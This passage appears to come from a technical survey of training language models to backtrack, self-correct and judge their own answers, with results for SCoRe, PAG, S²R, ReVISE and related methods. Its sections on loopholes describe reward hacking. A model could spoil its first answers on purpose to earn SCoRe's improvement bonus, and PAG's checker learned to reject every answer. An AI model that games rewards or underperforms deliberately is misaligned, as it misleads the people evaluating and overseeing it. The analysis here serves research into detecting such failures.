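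In one of their problems, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The polished solution has three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. The written-out search lists five possible first moves, starting with 74 − 44 = 30. It also lists 36 − 24 = 12 as a follow-up to that move, which would leave 30 and 12, but it explores the other four first moves before returning to this pair, where 30 − 12 gives 18.

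Gandhi and colleagues used 12 search strategies to generate 500,000 of these searches, of which only 57% reached the target. They trained one model with 250 million parameters on the searches and another on optimal solutions to the same problems. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.3% of problems, and the model trained on optimal solutions solved 25.7%. However, the search model used more compute because it generates far more text per problem.

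Further training for correctness raised the search model's accuracy by five or six points. The model could then solve about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved, so it was doing more than reproducing the searches in its training data.

The method has drawbacks. With five numbers, a single search can run to 60,000 tokens. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) warns that training on detailed searches can tie a model to the search method in its examples and make it too wordy. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes making the examples more useful by inserting the steps of an optimal solution into the model's own failed searches, so that each good step follows the kind of exploration the model would really do.

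Another method, ASTRO (Kim and colleagues, 2025), starts with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and makes more attempts on branches that have gone well. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026), ASTRO turns these searches into reasoning traces that include reflection and recovery.

### A special token for stepping back

A training example can also stop where the model should backtrack. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, used this format to teach Countdown to Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Half of their 500,000 examples were optimal solutions. The others consisted of a correct partial solution, one wrong step, and a special token meaning "step back". Yang and colleagues masked the wrong step so that the model learned to write the token after a mistake without learning to make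 the mistake.

To solve a new problem, the model first writes N candidate continuations. The software keeps those without the token. It removes the last step from some of the others and has the model continue from there. After b rounds of stepping back, the software chooses the candidate with the highest average token probability. The table shows accuracy with new sets of numbers and familiar targets.

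| Training data and method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal solutions, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| With backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| With backtracking examples, N = 32, b = 0 | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| With backtracking examples, N = 32, b = 1 | 73.5% | 64.1% |

Most of the gain appears before the model backtracks at all. Yang and colleagues suggest that the token works as a built-in check, because the software can discard candidates that contain it. This is plausible, but they did not apply the same selection method to 32 candidates from a model trained only on optimal solutions, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates. Backtracking added about three or four points, and further rounds added little because the new attempts were too similar to one another.

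Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the smaller model on correct solutions that its own search had found. One round of this raised its single-answer accuracy, measured without a search, by about 40 points, which suggests that backtracking can be useful for finding good training examples. The 2026 version of *Step Back to Leap Forward* also reports better performance and efficiency on mazes.

### Turning a model's failed branches into examples

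Yang and colleagues invented the mistakes in their data. Beresnev and colleagues instead collected mistakes from the model, using a framework called Pyligent. Pyligent requires a validator, which in their work is a program that checks each step against the exact rules of the task.

Pyligent lets the model add a step, finish with an answer, or return to a numbered earlier step. The model first trains on correct solutions to learn this format and gain some chance of proposing valid steps. It then tries several continuations of partial solutions, which the software stores in a tree. Each node is a step, and the path from the starting point to that node is a partial solution.

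When a branch leaves a good path after step i and later fails, the software creates a training example. The input is the whole failed branch, and the target output is "return to step i", along with the validator's reason for the failure. Successful branches become examples of adding a step or finishing. Exploration starts near the end of known solutions, where few steps remain, and moves towards the beginning in later rounds. The model trains on the new examples after each round.

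When the model chooses to return to step i, the software deletes everything after that step from the model's input. In an ordinary reasoning trace, the wrong passage would stay in the input and might encourage more errors, as in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues. But if all record of the branch disappears, the model may repeat it, so the software leaves a short note with the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the abandoned branch. The model also trains on examples that show how to continue after such a note.

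Beresnev and colleagues compared Pyligent with fine-tuning on correct solutions alone.

| Task | Model | Correct solutions only | Pyligent | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8% | 76.5% | 72.7 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 82% | 17 |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku, expert | Qwen3-4B | 48% | 66% | 18 |
| Mixed Sudoku with written explanations | Qwen3-4B | 31% | 58% | 27 |
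| Expert Sudoku with written explanations | Qwen3-4B | 20% | 34% | 14 |
| Blocksworld | Qwen3-4B | 29.4% | 50.4% | 21 |

The paper's abstract gives the gain on Blocksworld as 13 points, but the success rates in its results differ by 21.

The hidden-graph task requires backtracking by design. The model has to find a route from a start to a goal while seeing only the exits from its current position. It often cannot know that an exit leads to a dead end until it gets there, so copying perfect routes is of little use. The result shows that a very small model can learn to return from dead ends with just 300 training problems. It is weaker evidence about problems where better reasoning could have avoided the wrong turn.

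In Blocksworld, by contrast, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, most of the gain must have come from something other than backtracking. On 25.2% of the test tasks, Pyligent succeeded and the comparison model failed, but backtracking contributed to only a little over 11% of those successes. The model's own valid branches may have helped by giving it a wider range of correct steps to learn from.

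The repeated rounds also seem to matter. When Beresnev and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model once on all the examples Pyligent had collected, it solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the model trained in rounds. The gap was smaller for a version that explored the tree differently, at 74% against 81% on the mixed puzzles, and there was no gap on the expert ones.

These results also qualify Ye and colleagues' advice against light fine-tuning, since the Sudoku models improved with a form of LoRA. Qwen3's initial training was far more varied than that of Ye and colleagues' models, and probably included some text with mistakes and corrections.

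### Choosing where to return

A model can be right to backtrack but return to the wrong point. If it returns to a point too late in the solution, the original error remains, and if it goes back too far, it loses good work. Beresnev and colleagues draw on a theory by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025), in which the best point to return to is the latest one from which the model can still complete the solution.

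For example, suppose a graph has two routes, START–A–B–C–FAIL and START–A–D–GOAL. The model has moved from START through A and B to C, and finds that C leads only to FAIL. Beresnev and colleagues' grading system would treat its options as follows.

| Return to | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C, or a step that does not exist | Invalid | The target is the current step or is missing |
| B | Valid | B is an earlier step, but it cannot lead to GOAL |
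| START | Correct | START can lead to GOAL, but the model loses the good move to A |
| A | Perfect | A can lead to GOAL, and the next move, to B, was the mistake |

A return made before the model has gone wrong also gets only the "valid" grade. For instance, going back to START immediately after reaching A would abandon a good path.

On hidden graphs, 47.7% of the Pyligent model's backtracks were perfect, compared with 23.2% for the model trained only on correct solutions. In Blocksworld, only 14.4% were perfect. In Yang and colleagues' format, the model goes back one step at a time, so it doesn't have to choose how far back to go, but it must identify B as a bad position too before it can return to A.

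A model that backtracks better does not always solve more puzzles, because after returning to the right place it still has to find a better next step. On the mixed Sudoku puzzles, training the Pyligent models for three passes over the failed branches instead of one improved their backtracks but usually lowered the share of puzzles they solved.

### Applying the method to logic in ordinary language

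Programs can check moves in Sudoku and Blocksworld against exact rules, but there is no ready-made program for checking a sentence in an ordinary argument. To address this, *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to state the premises and earlier conclusions that each step uses, any background assumptions, and the new conclusion. A language model then translates these into formal logic that a solver can read.

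Suppose the premise is that Sam is Ana's father, the assumption is that every father is a parent, and the conclusion is that Sam is Ana's parent. The solver combines the first two statements with the claim that Sam is not Ana's parent. These three statements cannot all be true, so the conclusion follows.

Each step s then receives a score

λF(s) + (1 − λ)V(s)

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. F is 1 if the step relies only on the given premises and acceptable assumptions, and these are consistent with one another. Otherwise it is 0. V is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or cannot read the translation, and a value in between if the solver cannot settle the matter. If a step's score, or the average score so far, is too low, the model receives the reason and writes the step again.

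Hu and colleagues turned the resulting records into about 6,000 training examples. Each contains some verified steps, a mistake that a model actually made and the system rejected, a special backtracking token, and a verified continuation.

After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama-3.1-8B answered an average of 68.1% of questions correctly across eight benchmarks without the solver. The original model scored 56.8% with the solver. Mistral-7B improved by a similar amount, from 52.8% to 63.1%, but Qwen2.5-7B barely improved, from 70.6% to 71.2%.

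The quality of the individual steps improved less. Hu and colleagues measured it by giving each right answer credit for the share of its steps that passed the solver. Fine-tuning raised Llama's score from 32.1% to 39.2%, but the original model reached 47.2% with the solver running, so fine-tuning provided only part of the solver's benefit.

To test whether the recoveries mattered, Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on data without them. The model trained with recoveries had a larger share of verified steps on every benchmark. They made this comparison for only one model and reported only measures that involve step verification, so it is unclear how much of the gain in answer accuracy came from the recoveries and how much from training on verified solutions. The solver checks only the translation, so a translation error can make a bad step pass or a good one fail.

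### How much backtracking to include

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of recoveries in each training solution. They first fine-tuned models on artificial solutions with a fixed number of wrong branches, then used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their tasks were Countdown, Sudoku, and Arc 1D, in which the model must infer the rule that transforms one row of cells into another. The table shows accuracy after both stages.

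| Task and model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc 1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc 1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
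| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. All three models did best with no backtracks on Arc 1D and with one on Countdown. The Sudoku results are less clear. The smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% with five backtracks but zero with one or ten, which suggests that its training was unstable. The three tasks also differ in ways other than difficulty, so these results cannot establish a general rule.

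Ye and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added mistakes to the training data, up to an average of one per step, but three mistakes in an entire solution were too many for Cai and colleagues' Qwen models on Countdown. One likely reason is that a false start in Ye and colleagues' data takes only a few words, whereas a wrong branch in Countdown includes real calculations and takes up more of the solution. Yang and colleagues found that changing the ratio of backtracking examples to optimal solutions had little effect. With eight candidates and no stepping back, accuracy was 66.7% with half as many backtracking examples as optimal solutions and 65.1% with four times as many.

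### Learning to correct instead of copying corrections

Training on invented mistakes may not prepare a model to correct its own. In Yang and colleagues' data, two fifths of the mistakes were arithmetic errors, two fifths broke the rules by using unavailable numbers, and one fifth were legal moves in the wrong direction. But the 3-billion-parameter model was good at arithmetic and usually failed by not reaching the target. This mismatch may help explain why it did worse than the smaller model, although Yang and colleagues did not test this.

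A model can also learn the language of correction without learning to correct itself. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research on models that handle both images and text, in which imitation produced "pseudo-reasoning" with uninformative or wrong steps. Improvement after training on recoveries doesn't prove that a model has learned the skill either, because Cai and colleagues found that on some tasks, even fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers led to better results from later reinforcement learning.

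Preference training tries to make correction more selective. It shows the model two continuations of the same text and makes one more likely relative to the other. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), the shared text ends with a wrong step. The preferred continuation, c, points out the error and gives the right step. The rejected one, w, carries on from the error. The loss for each pair is

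−log σ(β[log(π(c)/π₀(c)) − log(π(w)/π₀(w))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy, β is a constant, and σ is the same function as in the formula for a probe. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to correct the error than to build on it. The wrong step is only part of the shared text, so the loss does not directly teach the model to write it.

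The researchers built 8,416 such pairs from an existing collection of right and wrong steps. They first trained the models to prefer a right next step to a wrong one, then trained them on the correction pairs. Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the two stages together raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The first stage alone raised it by 0.9 and 0.3 points, so the correction stage added only about 0.2 and 0.4. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error raised the total gains to 1.4 and 0.9 points.

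A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B shows why the number of corrections is a poor measure of success. Models trained with LEMMA and S²R, two earlier methods that use supervised fine-tuning on corrections, flagged 49.9% and 54.6% of their wrong steps. The preference-trained model flagged only 33.2% but scored 51.0% on MATH, compared with 50.4% for the original model. The LEMMA and S²R models scored 48.5% and 48.7%. The researchers suggest that supervised fine-tuning can lead a model to follow correction templates instead of revising real errors. The share of wrong steps flagged also doesn't account for the harm caused by false alarms.

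## Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A model trained to imitate corrections can learn their wording without learning to fix mistakes, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a correction for its result. However, a model can often earn a high reward without correcting anything, and much of the work described here aimed to prevent that.

### Why imitating corrections tends to fail

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tried to teach self-correction by imitation. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve problems from MATH and then revise its solutions, and turned the results into training data in two ways. In the first, called STaR, they kept only the attempts in which a wrong answer became right, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the process for three rounds. In the second, Pair-SFT, they placed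 a wrong solution before a right solution to the same problem, as if the model had corrected it. They also tried adding pairs of right answers to each dataset, so that the model would also train on examples of right answers left alone.

| Training | First answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 41.2% |
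| STaR with right pairs | 53.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 54.0% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 54.2% |
| Pair-SFT with right pairs | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |

Every example in the plain STaR data changes the answer, and the model trained on it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it had before training. When the Pair-SFT data also included pairs in which both answers were right, the trained model changed no answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model gives its best answer first and then repeats it with few or no edits. The best result in the table is a 1.8-point gain from the first answer to the second, or nine problems out of 500.

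They found a second cause of failure by testing a Pair-SFT model on two sets of first answers. One set came from the original model, which had also produced the mistakes in the training data. The other came from the model in training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting the original model's answers and worse at correcting its own. Fine-tuning had changed which mistakes it made, so those in the training data no longer matched its own. Mistakes by people or other models would probably match even less well, since the training data came from an earlier version of the same model.

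### How a group of attempts produces a training signal

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on attempts it has just written. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, the weight of an attempt with reward Rᵢ, known as its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies this formula to a model that writes code for charts and then revises it.

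If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1, each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so rarer successes count for more. A related method, RLOO, subtracts the average reward of the other seven attempts but does not divide by the standard deviation. With two right attempts, this gives +0.86 and −0.29, which are in the same ratio.

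Now suppose that each attempt includes a first answer and a revised answer, and that only the revised answer earns a reward. One attempt keeps a right answer, one corrects a wrong answer, one changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the other five are wrong both times. The two attempts that end with a right answer each get +1.73, and the other six each get −0.58. This signal rewards the model for ending with a right answer, but not specifically for correcting a wrong one.

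### SCoRe: two attempts and a bonus

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at each problem. In one example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the model has to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. It correctly reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8, or 192, but gives the remainder as 1. It then gets an instruction that there might be an error, which is the same whether or not the first answer was right. On the second attempt, the model replaces 8 with 1, gets 24, and gives the right remainder, 3.

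Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only the second attempt, with no other changes. Accuracy rose on both attempts, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon rarely changed its answer. They explain that a model can earn the full reward on the training problems either by learning to improve its first answer or by learning to get the first answer right and repeat it. Only the first strategy helps when the model makes a mistake on a new problem.

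SCoRe therefore trains the model in two stages. In Stage I, the second attempt earns the reward, and a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. The objective is to maximise

E[r₂] − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀)

where r₂ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the first attempt, π₁, have moved from those of the original model, π₀. It is zero when they are identical. The weight β is 0.1 in mathematics and 0.25 in code, compared with 0.01 for a milder penalty that applies throughout training. Because the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to raise its score by revising them.

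Stage II rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁) to the second, with α set to 10. This gives four possible outcomes, not counting the penalties for moving away from the original model.

| First answer to second answer | Reward for first | Reward for second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 0 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 11 |
| Right to right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right to wrong | 1 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |
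| Wrong to wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the example with eight attempts, the second answers would now earn 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for the rest. Their group-relative advantages would be about +2.04, +0.14, −1.95 and −0.05. SCoRe uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, but its bonus is also meant to make changes between right and wrong dominate the training signal.

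### The loophole in the bonus

In the table, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11 points, while two right answers earn only 2. A model that already knows the right answer could therefore game the reward by writing a wrong one first.

Whether a deliberate mistake earns more than a right answer depends on γ, the share of the second attempt's reward that counts towards the first. The first attempt is trained on r₁ + γ[r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)], where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is the weight on the bonus for improvement. A mistake that the model is sure to fix earns γ(1 + α), and a right answer that it keeps earns 1 + γ. The mistake earns more whenever γα is greater than 1, which for SCoRe's α of 10 means any γ above 0.1. Kumar and colleagues set γ to zero, so the first attempt is rewarded only for being right. They also tried a γ of 0.8 with an α of 1. Deliberate mistakes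 would not have earned more with those values, since γα is below 1, but the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports that a model spoiled its first answers when trained with the paper's own code, but gives no figures. Under the published reward, correcting a wrong first answer never earns more than answering correctly both times. Abbasloo and Cheng also check that first-answer accuracy does not fall during training.

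A weak check on the answer creates another loophole. *MM-ReCoder* shows a chart with overlapping text that received full marks from a rule-based reward. A second reward, from a model that judges the chart, can penalise the overlap.

Counting wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong changes helps distinguish these failures. If the model has stopped changing its answers, the first and second scores converge and both kinds of change approach zero, as they did for Pair-SFT with right pairs. If it revises indiscriminately, right-to-wrong changes rise. With plain STaR, they rose by 3.8 points while the first-answer score improved by 2.8, so the first-answer score alone would not have revealed the problem.

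If a model learns to spoil its first answers, the problem is easy to miss because the gain between attempts looks better. Suppose a model scores 60% on its first attempt and 64% on its second, a gain of 4 points. If it learned to get a third of its right answers wrong at first and then correct them, it would go from 40% to 64%, a gain of 24 points. Its final accuracy would be no better, and the only sign of the problem would be a lower first-attempt score than the original model's.

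### SCoRe's gains on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems and tested it on 500 other MATH problems. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. They tried to give every training method the same number of model samples and updates.

| Test and model | First answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Second answer |
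|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 52.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 41.4% |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, original | 53.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 64.6% |

On MATH, the change in accuracy between attempts improved by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of 4.4. Spoiling fewer right answers accounted for 14.4 of those points, and repairing more wrong ones for only 1.2. The share of wrong first answers that the model corrected rose from about 10% to 14.5%, but there were also fewer wrong answers to correct. The code results are better evidence of repair, since 7.3 of the 9.2 points came from extra corrections. First-answer accuracy fell slightly on HumanEval, but only by two of the test's 164 problems.

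The original model's second answers are a weak baseline, because asking it to revise made its answers much worse. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model for single answers instead, it scored 61.8% on its first attempt at MATH. SCoRe's second answers scored 64.4%, a gain of 13 problems out of 500, but required the model to write two solutions. Second answers scored 61.4% without Stage I and 62.6% without the bonus, so each component seems to help a little.

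With SCoRe, revising solutions raised accuracy more than writing new ones, using 32 solutions per problem in both cases. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. More rounds of revision helped only slightly, perhaps because SCoRe trains the model on only one round.

### Starting from the model's own mistakes

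SCoRe does not use supervised fine-tuning, but Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept it as the first stage of *S²R* and tried to avoid its usual problems. They sampled five solutions to each MATH problem from the model they were about to train. They built examples from these, with up to three wrong solutions, each followed by a check that identified it as wrong, and then a right solution and a check that accepted it. Examples for harder problems included more wrong solutions. As in some of the backtracking datasets, they masked the wrong solutions, so the model learned to write only the checks and the final solution.

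The first stage of S²R used 3,111 examples for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and between 4,300 and 4,700 each for Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the second stage, the models were trained on about 10,000 problems with one of two kinds of reward. The outcome-level reward is +1 if the last answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. Correcting a wrong answer therefore earns the same reward as answering correctly the first time. This gives the model no incentive to make mistakes on purpose, but also no extra incentive to correct them, so S²R relies on the first stage to teach self-correction.

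The process-level reward gives +1 to each correct solution and each check with a correct verdict, and −1 to the rest. Training compares each step only with steps that follow the same sequence of rewards. For example, a new solution written after a wrong answer and a correct check is compared with other solutions that follow the same two results. Ma and colleagues found that the process-level reward helped weaker models more, while the outcome-level reward worked better for stronger ones.

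S²R raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 500-problem MATH test from 51.0% to 81.6%. The same model scored 80.2%, or seven fewer correct answers, after imitating long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The number of traces matched the number of examples S²R used, not counting its reinforcement learning problems. The 30.6-point gain reflects both stages of S²R training, so it does not show how much came from correcting mistakes.

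*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* reports that S²R did worse than the original Llama model, but it describes S²R as a supervised fine-tuning method. It is unclear whether the comparison included S²R's reinforcement learning stage, so the result may reflect the first stage more than the whole method.

### Revising only after a failed check

SCoRe always has the model make a second attempt, even when the first is right. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model instead checks its first answer in words and revises it only if it judges the answer wrong. The model receives a reward for a correct verdict and SCoRe's improvement bonus for the revised answer. Training has no separate first stage.

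Jiang and colleagues trained every method with the same reinforcement learning settings. They used MATH's 7,500 training problems for the two weaker models and a set of about 17,000 problems for Qwen2.5-7B. They rebuilt SCoRe because its code was not public. The table gives first and final accuracy, averaged over 32 runs. The first two columns of results are for MATH, and the last is an average over four mathematics tests.

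| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2% → 52.4% | 28.7% → 26.6% | 32.7% → 32.8% |
| One attempt | 61.6% → 62.4% | 32.4% → 32.4% | 34.7% → 35.5% |
| Two attempts, no safeguards | 62.1% → 64.0% | 33.3% → 35.4% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| SCoRe | 61.9% → 63.9% | 32.0% → 35.2% | 34.8% → 37.4% |
| PAG | 62.2% → 65.2% | 35.1% → 36.7% | 36.3% → 38.3% |

PAG has the highest final accuracy on all three models, 0.9 to 1.5 points above SCoRe. SCoRe improved more between attempts on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but PAG still finished ahead on those models because its first answers were more accurate. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary training on single attempts accounts for most of the improvement over the original model.

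The results also suggest that collapse doesn't always lower accuracy. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with two attempts and no safeguards, the share of answers it changed fell sharply, yet its final accuracy matched SCoRe's. A model that changes few answers can still gain from revision if it mostly changes the wrong ones. But when Jiang and colleagues made PAG revise every answer, the share of changed answers collapsed in the same way, and final accuracy was clearly lower than with selective revision.

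PAG has a similar loophole. Jiang and colleagues normally train each check only on its own reward. When they also let rewards from the revised answer count towards the check, the model learned to reject every answer, right or wrong. Rejecting a right answer could earn credit because it led to another attempt that might succeed. First-answer accuracy might not reveal this failure, so an evaluator has to count how often the model rejects right answers.

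Adding the improvement bonus alone slightly lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy, from 64.7% to 64.4%. The bonus helped only when the researchers also normalised advantages separately for solutions and checks, which brought accuracy to 65.2%. They explain that mixing the two roles lets the scores for checks dilute the bonus.

With PAG, Qwen2.5-1.5B did better on MATH using eight solutions, one round of checking and revision, and a majority vote than using majority voting alone with four times the sampling budget. This budget counts solutions but not the text the model writes while checking them, so the saving in tokens would be smaller.

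### Teaching checking before correcting

Preference training can produce similar behaviour without reinforcement learning. In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) had the model choose between two special tokens at the end of each solution, one to stop and one to refine. They first collected right and wrong solutions from the model. In the first stage of training, the preferred token was stop after a right solution and refine after a wrong one. The second stage kept the pairs for right solutions, but after a wrong solution the preferred continuation was the refine token followed by the reference solution from the dataset. The model therefore still learns to correct its own mistakes by imitating examples.

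The researchers trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that had not been instruction-tuned. They used the training problems from GSM8K and 50,000 problems from an expanded version of MATH. They compared ReVISE with RFT, which fine-tunes the model on the reference solutions and its own correct solutions. With one sample per problem, the smaller model scored 28.1% on GSM8K with ReVISE and 26.2% with RFT. On MATH, it scored 13.4% with ReVISE and 12.6% with RFT, while the larger model scored 33.6% and 30.8%. ReVISE may use more tokens than RFT because it can write a second solution within its one sample.

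Training in two stages worked better than training all at once. When Lee and colleagues trained the small model on the full set of correction pairs in one stage, it scored 22.6% on GSM8K, 5.5 points less than with two stages, and the AUROC of its checks was 0.71 instead of 0.76. In the two-stage model, learning to correct slightly weakened the checking learned in the first stage, which suggests that the two skills can interfere. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* gives similar evidence for its own two stages, which teach better steps before correction. A fine-tuned Qwen2-7B model scored 55.6% on MATH with the stages in order and 53.3% when it learned both skills together.

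When ReVISE combines several solutions, it also uses the probability of the stop token as a measure of confidence. It adds the probabilities for each answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. Suppose two solutions give 12, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and one gives 15, with a probability of 0.8. A majority vote would choose 12, but ReVISE would choose 15. With eight solutions on GSM8K, this method scored 33.9%, compared with 33.2% for an ordinary majority vote over the same model's solutions, so most of ReVISE's advantage over the other methods came from training.

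To test whether the model was using its first solution, Lee and colleagues replaced each refinement with a fresh attempt. Refinement did better on both GSM8K and MATH. But the fresh attempts used random sampling, while the refinements used the most probable token at every step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the earlier work.

### Retraining SCoRe on newer models

Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe's training on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B in 2026. They kept its two stages and its bonus of 10, and gave every method the same data, starting model, answer checker, learning rate and batch size. In their test, unlike SCoRe's, the model answered, wrote the strongest case it could against its own answer, and then gave a final answer. The table shows accuracy before and after this challenge, averaged over nine benchmarks and three training runs.

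| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% → 50.0% | 27.0% → 19.9% |
| Reward for a single answer | 54.1% → 50.1% | 37.0% → 23.1% |
| Reward for a revised answer, penalty for abandoning a right one | 54.2% → 50.8% | 36.9% → 28.5% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% → 53.2% | 32.9% → 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% → 55.9% | 36.9% → 37.8% |

SCoRe's final results were better than the simpler revision method's on both models, which supports its more elaborate design. However, its first answers on Gemma were about 4 points worse than those of the other trained models and varied widely between training runs, possibly because SCoRe spent half of its 100 training steps on Stage I, when the first answer earns no reward.

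Self-Disagreement, Abbasloo and Cheng's own method, trains the model on the same kind of challenge that the test uses and rewards it for judging the challenge correctly, so its lead comes partly from practice. To make the comparison fairer, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version of Qwen3-8B the same first answers and the same counterarguments, written by Gemini-3.8-flash. When the first answer was right and the counterargument wrong, the SCoRe model kept the right answer 26.9% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the original model and 78.0% for Self-Disagreement. When the counterargument was right, SCoRe accepted it 98.4% of the time and Self-Disagreement 73.4%. SCoRe's training included a general warning that there might be an error, but no specific argument for the model to accept or reject.

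## Training a model to judge its own answers

In PAG and ReVISE, the model judges an answer as part of correcting it. Other researchers train judging as a separate task. The model receives a problem and a solution it wrote earlier, works through the solution, and ends with a verdict of right or wrong. A program has already compared the solution's answer with the answer key, so it can score the verdict automatically. If the solution gave 398 for 17 × 24, the verdict "wrong" earns 1 and "right" earns 0.

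The reinforcement learning algorithm can stay the same, with several checks of one solution forming the group. The solution is part of the prompt, so training never directly rewards the model for solving the problem.

### Why right and wrong attempts must balance

Suppose 90% of the solutions in the training data are right, and the model receives a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. A model that calls every solution right averages 0.90. A model that catches half of the wrong solutions but rejects a tenth of the right ones is more useful, yet it averages only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, so training would favour the first model. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the first model averages 0.50 and the second 0.70.

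The imbalance also changes during training, because a model's attempts are mostly wrong at first and mostly right later. Chen and colleagues therefore put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions into every batch. They also draw the solutions from many problems and leave out problems that the model never solved.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the reward instead. When a fraction p of the attempts at a problem are correct, the model earns 2(1 − p) for accepting a correct attempt and 2p for rejecting a wrong one. If six of eight attempts are correct, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. A model that accepts every attempt earns 2p(1 − p) on average, and so does one that rejects every attempt. This is half of the 4p(1 − p) that a perfect judge earns, whatever the value of p.

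How these weights act is not entirely clear from the published equations. All the checks in a group concern the same solution, so every correct verdict in the group earns the same amount, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels that amount out. The weights could still matter if the reward included fixed penalties, as it did for the larger of the two models, which lost 0.5 for writing code or for giving a verdict without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that the weights clearly improved this model's verdicts and helped the smaller model less.

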